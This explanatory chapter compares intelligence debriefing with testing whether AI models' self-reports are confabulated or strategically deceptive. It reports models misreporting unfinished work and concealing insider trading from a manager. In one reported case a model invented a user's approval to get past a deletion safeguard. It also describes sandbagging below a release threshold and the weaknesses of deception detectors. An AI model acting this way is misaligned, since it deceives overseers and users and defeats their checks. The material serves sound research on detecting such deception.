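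According to a CIA memorandum about the committee's request to see Hart's study, House investigators asked how the agency could reject two earlier studies so soon after completing them. Solie finished his report only eight months after the critics finished theirs. He had a year of new interviews to draw on and could reasonably have reached a different conclusion, but the agency needed to explain which of the old arguments had failed and why.

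Some critics also argue that clearing Nosenko made CIA officers reluctant to suspect anyone. They point to Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985 and whom the FBI did not arrest until 1994. This is plausible because officers who had seen suspicion ruin careers had good reason to avoid it. But Angleton's mole hunts had done much of that damage, and the CIA could have become too trusting even if Nosenko was genuine. The later reluctance is therefore not evidence about whether he was genuine, though it is a reason to be careful about the lessons drawn from the case.

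### Keeping the innocent explanations honest

An officer should decide what would count against a source before he hears the answer. For example, before asking Nosenko about Oswald, he could write down that a conflict over something Nosenko said he had read himself would count against Nosenko, but a conflict over a date would not. He should also write down what would count in Nosenko's favour.

An innocent explanation also needs support from something other than the discrepancy it is meant to explain. The officer should check whether the alleged cause was present when the source made the statement, as Bagley did with drink and mistreatment. If he thinks the KGB withheld information from its officers, he should look for evidence that it withheld information on this subject from the source. An explanation without such support may still be true, but the officer should record it as a possibility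 and leave the discrepancy open.

The open discrepancies belong on a list that stays with the file after the service has made its decision. For Nosenko, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Working judgement | What is still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| There were microphones in the American embassy | Accept: searchers found them | Why he said there were none in the new wing, if Epstein is right that searchers later found 134 |
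| The KGB recalled him in February 1964 | Reject: he admitted inventing it | Why Fedora confirmed it |
| He was a lieutenant colonel | Reject: he admitted he was a captain | Whether the rank on his travel document was really a colleague's mistake |
| The KGB kept Oswald under surveillance in Minsk | Undecided: his statements conflict | Why he denied it in July 1964 |
| The KGB never spoke to Oswald | Do not rely on it: nobody has confirmed it | Why the KGB would ignore him, and how Nosenko could be so sure |

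Someone should review the list whenever a new source or document appears. Solie thought a new source who could say more about Nosenko was very unlikely to appear, and he wanted a decision soon. That was fair to Nosenko, who had already waited more than four years. But the Soviet book of wanted people that recorded Nosenko's death sentence dates from 1969, the year after Solie's report, so useful evidence could still turn up.

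## Recognising confabulation in what an AI model says about itself

An officer who catches a source in a false statement has to ask whether the source believed it and, if not, whose purpose it served. Engineers now ask much the same questions about AI models. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues imagine a company that catches its coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software, putting a bug into the program that monitors the agent. The model may only have been confused, even though the bug looks like sabotage, and the company would fix a confused model very differently from one working against it.

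The engineers can ask the model why it did this, but its answer may also be false, whether or not the bug was an accident.

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It answers questions about itself the same way it answers questions about the French Revolution, by generating text that fits, one word or part of a word at a time. Its self-report, meaning what it says about its own actions, reasons, knowledge or internal states, may well be true, but it need not come from any examination of what the model did.

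A false self-report is a confabulation if it fills a gap in memory or self-knowledge without intent to deceive. People confabulate too. In a study psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often chose the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen on quality, and none mentioned the position.

### How a model comes to give a false account

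The clearest example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examines what happened inside one of the company's Claude models as it added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

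The researchers suggest that the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic, because nobody had written that down. On this account, the model had no reason to mislead anyone about the sum. However, the tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even for a short question, so it is better at showing that the two paths exist than at ruling out a third.

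The same limit applies to a case that looks less innocent. When the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, which the model could not easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to supply steps that led there. They compared this with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, or speaking without caring whether it is true.

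A model can also report a past decision that it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which they had chosen. These models' internal state depends entirely on the text they have processed. That text was the same in every run until the last question, so no run could contain a secret choice different from any other run's. The models still named a choice, and their answers ranged across all ten options.

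When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the text beforehand, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%, so they could keep to a secret number if they had one. The models also gave reasons for whatever choice was in the text, but they reported the real reason only when the text had supplied it.

Missing information may also explain some more elaborate stories. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model often claimed to have run code when it had no means of doing so, and when users challenged it, it defended the claim with further invented details, such as having used a laptop outside the chat. One possible cause Transluce suggested was that the system discarded the model's private reasoning after each answer, so when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, it no longer had access to that reasoning.

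Claude could have replied that it didn't know. Anthropic's researchers found that it declines to answer by default, but that internal signals of a familiar name switch this default off. This can happen even when Claude knows nothing else about the person, and it then makes something up. When the researchers activated these signals artificially, Claude said that an unknown man called Michael Batkin played chess. They did not test questions about the model itself, but "How did you do that?" is a very familiar question with many familiar answers, so it could plausibly have the same effect.

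### What models can detect inside themselves

Despite these failures, a model may still have some access to its own processing. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, while it processed a text in capital letters, then subtracted the activations for an ordinary text to get a pattern that roughly represented "all caps". In another conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

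Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named planted concepts about 20% of the time. They were the most capable models Lindsey tested, but more capable ones have since replaced them, so the figure may not describe current models. Lucky guesses cannot explain the result, because Anthropic's publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing planted, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted that some unreleased variants often reported thoughts that were not there.

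Even in a successful report, Lindsey could independently check only whether the model had detected the planted concept and named it correctly. The model also described the concept as "overly intense", for example, and it may have made that up.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model gave a false account of its own intentions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of the model's replies, where it made no sense, and asked about it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. This is good evidence of access, because the answer depended on the model's earlier internal state. The false account is also about as close as a model can come to an honest error, because the model used the right kind of evidence, which a researcher had tampered with.

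Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. How often the models succeeded depended on the layer in which the researchers planted the concept:

| Model | Noticed a planted concept | Named the right concept | False alarms with nothing planted |
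|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Qwen misnamed the planted concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those wrong answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partly identified the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it was, and then make up an answer. They compared this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behaviour.

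Their experiments also show that a questioner can easily spoil the evidence. Mentioning the planted concept in the conversation beforehand raised Qwen's rate of naming it correctly by up to 17.7 percentage points, while its rate of noticing it rose by at most 11.4. A debriefer who mentions the answer in his question creates the same problem. The planted patterns also made Qwen agree to some absurd claims. At one setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

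A model that correctly reports tampering with its activations may have detected only that something is odd, without being able to tell whether the oddity is in its own processing or in what it has read. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but the researchers did not tamper with its activations. Four downloadable models often reported tampering in these trials too, even after the researchers had told them to distinguish the two cases. The researchers could not test Lindsey's Claude models this way, because only Anthropic can access their activations.

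They also re-examined experiments in which models had correctly predicted labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well. A model can describe itself accurately by working out what a system like itself would probably do, as an outsider could.

The newest results are mixed. *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026) tested models that process both images and text. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of planted concepts and gave no false alarms when nothing was planted, but it named only 3.3% of them. Gemma-3-27B did better, naming concepts more often when asked about its thoughts than the planted pattern alone would make it mention them, so at least one model seems to have some access to the content. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also cites work in which trained models detected planted patterns they had not encountered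 before, without false alarms. Current models may report on themselves poorly partly because few developers have trained them to do it well.

For now, a model's report that something went wrong deserves more weight than its description of what went wrong. Lindsey told VentureBeat that people would be drawing the wrong lesson if they believed everything a model said about itself.

### Invented pasts and unfinished work

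Planted concepts are an artificial test. In ordinary use, false self-reports are more often about what a model has done or who it is.

In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) studied conversations in which a user described a personal experience and invited the model to respond in kind. The model invented a past for itself on about 40% of its turns, including pets, a working-class childhood and a recent breakup. It still did so on 22% of turns when its instructions described it as a plain assistant, so the role Chen had given it was not the whole cause. An instruction not to claim a past reduced the rate from 39% to 1%, while an unrelated instruction had no such effect.

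The 40% applies only to conversations that invited the model to share personal stories. In Chen's first attempt, users sought support without asking the model to share anything, and the rate was about zero. Chen calls the invented stories deception and says their purpose is to deepen rapport, but the experiment did not test for a purpose. People usually answer a personal story with one of their own, and a model trained on their conversations could copy the habit without having any purpose.

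Other models made things up while working. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, partly to promote a tool that checked benefits eligibility. Most of the emails contained factual errors, inventions "or possibly lies, depending on what you think counts". The agents had made up most of the addresses too, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An agent trying to deceive journalists would have wanted the emails to arrive. The invented addresses are therefore much easier to explain as confabulation, which makes confabulation a more likely explanation for some of the other errors.

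Developers have begun to publish rates of misreported work. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's September report on testing Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a section headed "Lying about its own work" covers training episodes, the practice tasks from which a model learns. An automated classifier flagged an episode if the model's final report contradicted what it had actually done. On tasks that the models had in common, the rates were:

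| Model | Episodes with a false final report |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46% |
| More recent models | 0.16% to 0.30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |

The rate for Mythos 5.1 is about one episode in 560, compared with one in 170 for Opus 4.6. Both rates are from training, not use by customers, and the true rates are probably higher because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. A classifier that compares a report with a record can detect that the report is false, but it cannot distinguish a lie from a confabulation.

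In two incidents from Anthropic's own use of Fable 5.1, the model made up words from a user. In one, it needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In the other, it was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Both kinds of incident were very rare. The first invention got the model past a safeguard and let it continue with its task, so it looks much more like a lie than the second, which had no obvious use.

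There is also direct evidence against treating every such case as innocent. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, tasks it could not do. The model sometimes claimed to have done them anyway, and Halstead and Westover report that its written reasoning frequently revealed intentional deception. How far such reasoning can be trusted is a separate question, but writing down a plan to mislead the user is quite different from misdescribing how one adds numbers.

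### Fitting the four kinds of false statement to models

The four kinds of false statement that a debriefer meets are a useful starting point for models, but each fits badly somewhere.

| Kind of false statement | Nearest example in a model | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Describing the school method of addition | The model may hold the right information elsewhere in its activations |
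| Embellishment | Claiming to have finished a task | Training can produce the claim without any hope of gain |
| Self-protective lie | Inventing a user's approval for a forbidden step | It is unclear what the model has to lose |
| Directed deception | Asserting a falsehood because a company's instructions ask for it | The falsehood may serve a goal that no outsider gave the model |

The second row needs the most care. A defector who falsely claims to be a major hopes for a better room. A model that reports an unfinished task as finished may look just as boastful, but training offers another explanation. Developers often score a model's attempts at a task, automatically or with another model as judge, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the judge cannot tell finished work from a confident claim of finished work, training will reward both equally and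 make false claims more common. The model need not have considered what the reader would believe. The effect resembles embellishment, but a debriefer would find no vanity behind it.

If this explanation is right, better judges should reduce the false claims. The falling rates in Anthropic's system card are consistent with that, but the company trained each model on a different mix of tasks, and other changes could have caused the fall.

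Belief also works differently in a model than in a person. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Hallucination to Scheming* that a model may represent the correct answer internally and still give a false one merely because of how it was trained. So even proof that a model "knew" the truth would not show that it aimed to mislead.

Models can also give false answers by chance, which has no good human equivalent except perhaps a slip of the tongue. Most systems pick each word partly at random from those the model rates as likely. Shkolnikov showed two models a log and asked a yes-or-no question about it, after measuring which answer each model was more likely to give. The random step could pick the false answer in a minority of cases (123 of 480 for one model and 31 of 480 for the other), because the system usually removed the unlikely answer first. In those cases, about one answer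 in five was false, including some where the true answer was more likely.

The fourth kind has a fairly exact counterpart in AI models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when it was instructed to and judged the harm to be low. These falsehoods serve whoever wrote the instructions, just as a planted source's lies serve the intelligence service that sent him. But AI researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model misleads the listener to serve a goal of its own. Debriefers usually ask who sent the source, but in that case no one did.

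### Whether "belief" and "intent" apply

Some researchers avoid the problem by defining deception without either word. Shi and colleagues, following earlier work, define it as producing outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs in recipients. On this definition, an invented citation is deceptive even if the model had no aim.

They then place each case on a scale. Behavioural deception, a side effect of training, is at one end and includes hallucination (confident false statements about the world) and most flattery of users. Strategic deception is at the other end, and they require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance it, and chooses the output for that reason. In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. As with the false claim to be a major, the same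 statement can have different causes. The model may lack good information, may have learned to agree with users, or may be trying to keep this user in the conversation.

Shkolnikov prefers to reserve "deceit" for cases with intent, and gives the example of a program that flips two coins. The first coin decides whether the program says it will trade on inside information, and the second decides whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the program will say that it will trade and that it won't admit it. Anyone who judged only by the outcome would call the program deceitful, even though it did not choose concealment because of the effect on a listener.

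In a 2023 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader. It received an inside tip, traded on it and hid this from its manager. Shi and colleagues list this as a documented case of strategic deception. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied the role and the pressure to make money, so the experiment does not show that the model had a deceptive objective of its own.

Both can be right, because they answer different questions. A planted source also gets his objective from someone else, and he is clearly deceiving his debriefers. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside, and treats its origin as a further question about whether the model is an agent in its own right. An engineer deciding what to repair needs to know the origin, since the fault may lie in the prompt, the training or the model's own aims. A user who relied on a false report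 that the tests passed is harmed equally in every case, which is a good reason to keep the broader definition for measuring how often models mislead people.

### Checking a model's account of itself

Someone questioning a model has some advantages over Nosenko's interrogators. The system can keep a complete log of the commands a model ran and the results it received, so a claim to have tested a program is easy to check. The log also shows whether the model had the information it claims to be reporting. If a model could not run code, or could no longer see its earlier reasoning, its account of either is at best a guess.

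A questioner can also return to the same point in the conversation and ask again many times, without the model remembering the earlier attempts. If its answers vary, as they did for the secret number, it probably has no stored fact to report. Consistent answers prove much less, because a model can be consistently wrong. It might describe the school method of addition every time, and Qwen's wrong guesses were usually "apple". The questioner can also give another model the same conversation and ask what the first one probably did. If the second model's answer is just as good, the self-report adds little.

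Omissions are easier to miss than false claims. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 standard tests of model deception and found that all of them covered invented content, but only 18% covered omissions. If a model's report lists three passing tests but doesn't mention that the model skipped a fourth, the report contains nothing false, so a classifier that looks for contradictions may not flag it. The questioner should compare the report with the whole log, not only with the actions the report mentions.

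## Testing whether an AI model's false self-report is strategic

A coding agent reports that all four tests of a program passed, but its log shows that it never ran the fourth. The report is therefore false, but the log doesn't show why the agent made it. The agent may have lost track of the tests, or training may have taught it to report success at the end of every task. It may also have hidden the skipped test because an honest report would have put it at a disadvantage, and only that would be strategic deception.

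False reports of this kind are common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review and compared their final reports with their logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely, even though seeing a single line of a file counted as covering it. The agent claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported.

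Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce false reports without any plan to mislead. Graders may have rewarded reports that only looked complete, or the training tasks may have been so easy that the models always did what they reported, and so never learned to report work only when they had done it. They did not test either explanation, but both are ordinary enough that a false report is weak evidence of strategy.

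An omission is even weaker evidence of deception. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared reports with logs from 5,115 agent sessions and found that the average report mentioned only 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. An omission becomes suspicious if the agent's reports leave out failures more often than successes.

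### Asking the same question many times

If an engineer reruns a model from just before its report, invented details will often differ between runs. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measurement called semantic entropy. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups. For ten answers, the entropy ranges from zero, when they all mean the same thing, to about 3.3 bits, when they all mean different things. Grouping by meaning stops the program from treating "test four passed" and "the fourth test succeeded" as a disagreement.

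Where the engineer restarts the conversation matters because the model's earlier answer can influence its next one. In Shkolnikov's secret-number experiment, a model that had named a number favoured it about 99% of the time as long as the answer stayed in the conversation. An engineer who asks again in the same conversation may therefore mistake the model's repetition of a made-up answer for memory.

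The test fails on stable confabulations, such as a model's claim that it adds by the method taught in school, because their entropy is zero. Scattered answers don't rule out lying either, because a liar who makes up a new excuse each time will also produce them. The test can suggest whether the report reflects a fixed answer, but it is weak evidence of motive.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely each of their own answers was to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. A second model read the written reasoning and labelled each answer as deceptive or not. When nobody had asked for a falsehood, deceptive answers tended to get lower truth ratings. In a random pair of one deceptive and one non-deceptive answer, the chance that the deceptive one had the lower rating was 86% to 88% for a Qwen model and 72% to 83% for a GLM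 model, compared with 50% for guessing. Defensibility ratings were less useful for detecting deception, but they may matter more to users. In a blind comparison of deceptive answers, 78% of the time readers were more willing to follow the one the model had rated easier to defend.

Low ratings could reflect the instructions the model was given when it answered. Asad and colleagues therefore showed the model the question and its answer in a new conversation, without those instructions. Deceptive answers were still rated only 0.16 to 0.56 on average, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others.

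The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models gave their false answers average truth ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues thought the models behaved as though they believed what they had been trained to say. If so, the falsehoods were closer to honest errors than to lies, and the method was right not to flag them. But a model that had learned to overrate its lies would give the same ratings.

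### Changing what the model stands to gain

Strategic deception should depend on what the speaker can gain by it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on this idea with 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact. They first asked a model about the fact in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing publicity for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. They then asked about the same fact three times without that incentive, and added two indirect questions if the answer was a simple yes or no. They counted the model's first answer as a lie only if the later answers agreed with each other and the first answer contradicted them. If the later answers varied, the researchers recorded the model as having no belief about the fact.

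This design separates lying from ignorance because a model that is sincerely wrong about a fact will get it wrong in both conditions. Among ten well-known models of early 2025, lie rates ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Newer models have replaced all ten, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate in their neutral answers but less honest under pressure. The automated scoring agreed with human labels on 86.4% of 150 examples.

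An engineer can use the same method on the agent that skipped the fourth test. In an invented example, he takes two agents, copies each one's log up to just before it writes its report, and has it write the report 20 times under each of three instructions. Each agent's work is the same every time, so only the instruction and chance can change its report.

| Instruction added before the report | False reports by agent A | False reports by agent B |
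|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on the report | 10 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| If you skipped a test, another agent will take over the task | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| The same, but the reader has already seen the log | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Agent A gives a false report about half the time, regardless of what it stands to lose, so the engineer should look for a confusing log or a bad habit from training. But he may also have overlooked the incentive that matters to this agent.

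Agent B is more worrying because its false reports rise from 2 to 11 when it has something to lose by being honest. If the instruction made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about six times in a thousand. Twenty runs are too few to reliably detect smaller effects, since chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 2 and 6 nearly a quarter of the time.

The last row helps distinguish strategy from habit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit rather than an attempt to fool him. Agent B mostly stops giving false reports when they can no longer fool the reader, so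 a simple habit of hiding bad news under pressure explains its behaviour less well.

Shkolnikov ran a version of this comparison in which two models played a trader who had used an inside tip, and varied whether the trader's manager already knew. When she did not know, the models leaned more towards concealment, on average by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The difference depended heavily on how the questions were worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones, so a test that used a single wording could have shown a strong effect or almost none.

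A model may also treat the incentive as part of a story. In one MASK example, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and unflinching gaze, as if writing fiction. MASK would score this as a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. If the model takes the scene for fiction, it may be playing a part rather than trying to deceive.

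Sometimes the prompt may change what the model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, but it easily gave up the roles in MASK when they told it to stop roleplaying. A researcher would find that Gemini's two statements about its identity contradict each other, but Gemini may have been sincere both times. The engineer with the coding agents can reduce both problems by using the company's real tasks and changing the wording as little as possible.

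### Reading the model's activations

A lying model might also differ internally from a mistaken one, even if both give the same answer. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for such a difference in models' activations using residual rank, the share of a model's activity that remains after its eight strongest patterns are removed. Nyoma expected residual rank to be higher when a model had to represent both the truth and a lie.

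In the most relevant experiment, two small models played a bluffing game. Each model was instructed to make the user believe something false, but had to invent the lie itself. For comparison, it answered the same question while helping a teammate. Every lie had a higher residual rank than the matching truthful answer, across 24 facts for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Phi-3-mini. Telling the models to hide their deception did not make the lies harder to detect.

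These samples are very small. A method that picked the lie correctly only 76% of the time would still get 11 out of 11 about one time in twenty, and one that was correct 88% of the time would get 24 out of 24 about as often. The instruction to mislead was also present for every lie and absent for every truthful answer, so the measure may have detected the instruction rather than the lies. Truthful answers that the models gave despite the instruction would have been a better comparison, but Nyoma kept only the facts on which they lied.

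Nyoma also found that on a still smaller model, confabulations had a higher residual rank than honest answers. The measure could therefore confuse uncertainty with deception unless testers had a truthful answer to the same question to compare. This is a serious fault in a test meant to tell confabulation from lying, although the measure separated the two perfectly on Phi-3-mini.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a larger study by the UK AI Security Institute, gives more reason for caution. The researchers tested three detectors that use a model's activations or the probabilities it gives to possible answers. One detector reads the activations as the model answers a question about whether it lied. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, was 81% to 85% when models were told to lie. It fell to between 50% and 65% on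 models the researchers had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers also corrected a calibration fault in an earlier detector, whose published success rate of at least 96%, with 1% false alarms, dropped to 73.2%.

Testing a deception detector requires examples in which the model is known to be deceiving. To know this, a researcher must know what the model believes, which is what the detector was supposed to find out. Smith and colleagues think we lack enough good examples. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only be responding by reflex rather than deceiving.

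Cooney and colleagues partly got around this by training models that wrote down their hidden belief while reasoning. One model believed its user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Yet when it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine *allée*. This is good evidence of the belief because the translation depended on it, even though the request didn't ask about it. Across a range of such indirect tasks, the better version of these models acted on its hidden belief 78% of the time.

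A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, with 82% balanced accuracy. This figure overstates the judge's ability, since the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief. An explicit plan to mislead is still among the clearest evidence available, but its absence proves little. Smith and colleagues expect future models may deceive without writing such a plan.

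### Asking for a confession

The simplest test is to ask the model what it did wrong, but this works badly without special training. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own conduct correlated at only 0.04 with what they did, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them about AI assistants in general worked slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16, so they may have known more about assistants in general than about themselves.

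OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way of training a model to report honestly on its own answers. After answering a user, the model is prompted to write a confession in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits affects the score of its original answer. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right, then admitted in the confession that it had not met the requirement.

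Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including any where it followed instructions, so it doesn't mean the model confessed to 95.6% of its misconduct. If it had broken instructions in 22% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to a fifth of its violations.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually the easiest way for a model to earn the reward. If a false confession fools the judge half the time, the model does better by telling the truth as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time, and a model that cheated can usually show exactly how. The incentive to be honest should be weaker when the judge cannot check the confession, or when the model can predict which lies will succeed.

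OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. So if a model does not confess to a false report, that is not a sign that the report was strategic, and may even be slight evidence of an honest error.

Confessions were also better at revealing what a model did than its motive, which is the point at issue here. In one test, the instructions said that developers would not release the model if it scored above 50%, and some models deliberately answered badly. After confession training, the results on this test appeared to get worse, mostly because of borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask but reveal nothing about those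 they did not think to ask.

Training a model to be honest about small matters may make it more honest about larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 to admit its factual mistakes. When they later gave it a hidden objective and questioned it, it tended to reveal the details. But models can also confess to the wrong thing. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied small add-ons that make a model describe behaviours that training has hidden in it. An earlier add-on missed some of the behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own add-on detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented reports.

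An engineer therefore needs to compare a confession with the log. If the coding agent says that it never ran the fourth test, the log can confirm this. If the agent adds that it was afraid of losing the task, the log can show that it had read the warning, but not that the warning caused it to skip the test.

Because logs are long, the debriefer may want another model to compare them with the self-report, but that model may wrongly accuse honest reporters. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) tested how well models judge a reporter's honesty from a verified record. In one pair of situations, a Qwen model recognised 93% of lying reporters but only 84% of honest ones. If 100 reports in 1,000 were lies, a judge with these rates would catch about 93 of them and wrongly accuse about 140 honest reporters, so most of its accusations would be false.

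### What a later answer cannot show

Several of these tests use one answer to interpret another. Shkolnikov objects that every new question changes the model's state, so a later answer does not show what the model believed when it gave the earlier one.

The objection is clearest for a study by Wu and colleagues, who looked for unprompted deception. They gave models rules about who could contact whom, then asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. The models' errors differed between complete chains and chains with a missing link, which Wu and colleagues took as evidence of a hidden aim. They also asked a simpler question afterwards and treated the answer as what the model had really believed.

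But an easier question may help a model find an answer it had not reached before. A pupil who gets a ten-step sum wrong, then gets one step right when the teacher asks about it separately, was not lying the first time. The lopsided errors could also arise because the model is bad at noticing missing links and so answers yes too often. This error brings the model no benefit and would be just as systematic if no user ever read the answer.

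The criticism also applies to MASK, though less strongly. Its neutral questions show what a model says when it has no reason to mislead, and repeating them gives some assurance that the answer is stable. We can reasonably infer that the model could have given the same answer under pressure, but the experiment does not measure a belief at that moment.

The objection is weaker against the comparison of agent B's reports, because that comparison does not depend on the agent's account of its beliefs. The engineer knows from the log that the fourth test never ran, and he knows that his instructions changed how often the agent reported this. He can reasonably conclude that the prospect of losing the task contributed to the false reports, even if he cannot tell what the agent actually believed.

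An engineer who identifies a strategy may still be wrong about where it came from. Shkolnikov gave models a reason to conceal an inside tip, and in another condition also told them how to conceal it. Adding the tactic increased the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. An experimenter who supplies both a motive and a plan therefore learns little about whether the model would have devised the plan alone. Shi and colleagues ask whether strategy or a side effect of training better explains the evidence, and allow that both may contribute. That is a sensible standard for an engineer, who has to decide what to repair before anyone has settled whether models have aims of their own.

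### How this differs from questioning a person

| Method | With a human source | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | He remembers his last answer and may have rehearsed it | An engineer can restart from the same point, with no memory of the earlier attempt |
| Changing the incentive | An officer cannot repeat the same first interview with a different reward | An engineer can run each version many times, but the model may suspect a test |
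| Comparing with records | Records are often missing or in the hostile service's hands | Logs can record every action, but not the reason for it |
| Measuring reactions | A polygraph responds to fear as well as lying | Activations are open to inspection, but nobody has a reliable pattern for deception |
| Making it safe to admit a lie | A friendly interviewer can reduce the cost of an admission | Training can reward the admission, but the model may leave out its motive |

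Nosenko's questioners would have found it especially useful to be able to start again with a source who had not heard their earlier questions. By the time Solie met him, Nosenko knew which parts of his story the CIA doubted, and no later interviewer could undo that.

A person's later explanation is not fully reliable either, as the shoppers who praised identical stockings showed. But a defector lived through the events he describes and may remember what he wanted at the time. A model may have no record of an earlier motive except the text in front of it, so its explanation may be correct but does not deserve the extra weight given to a witness's account.

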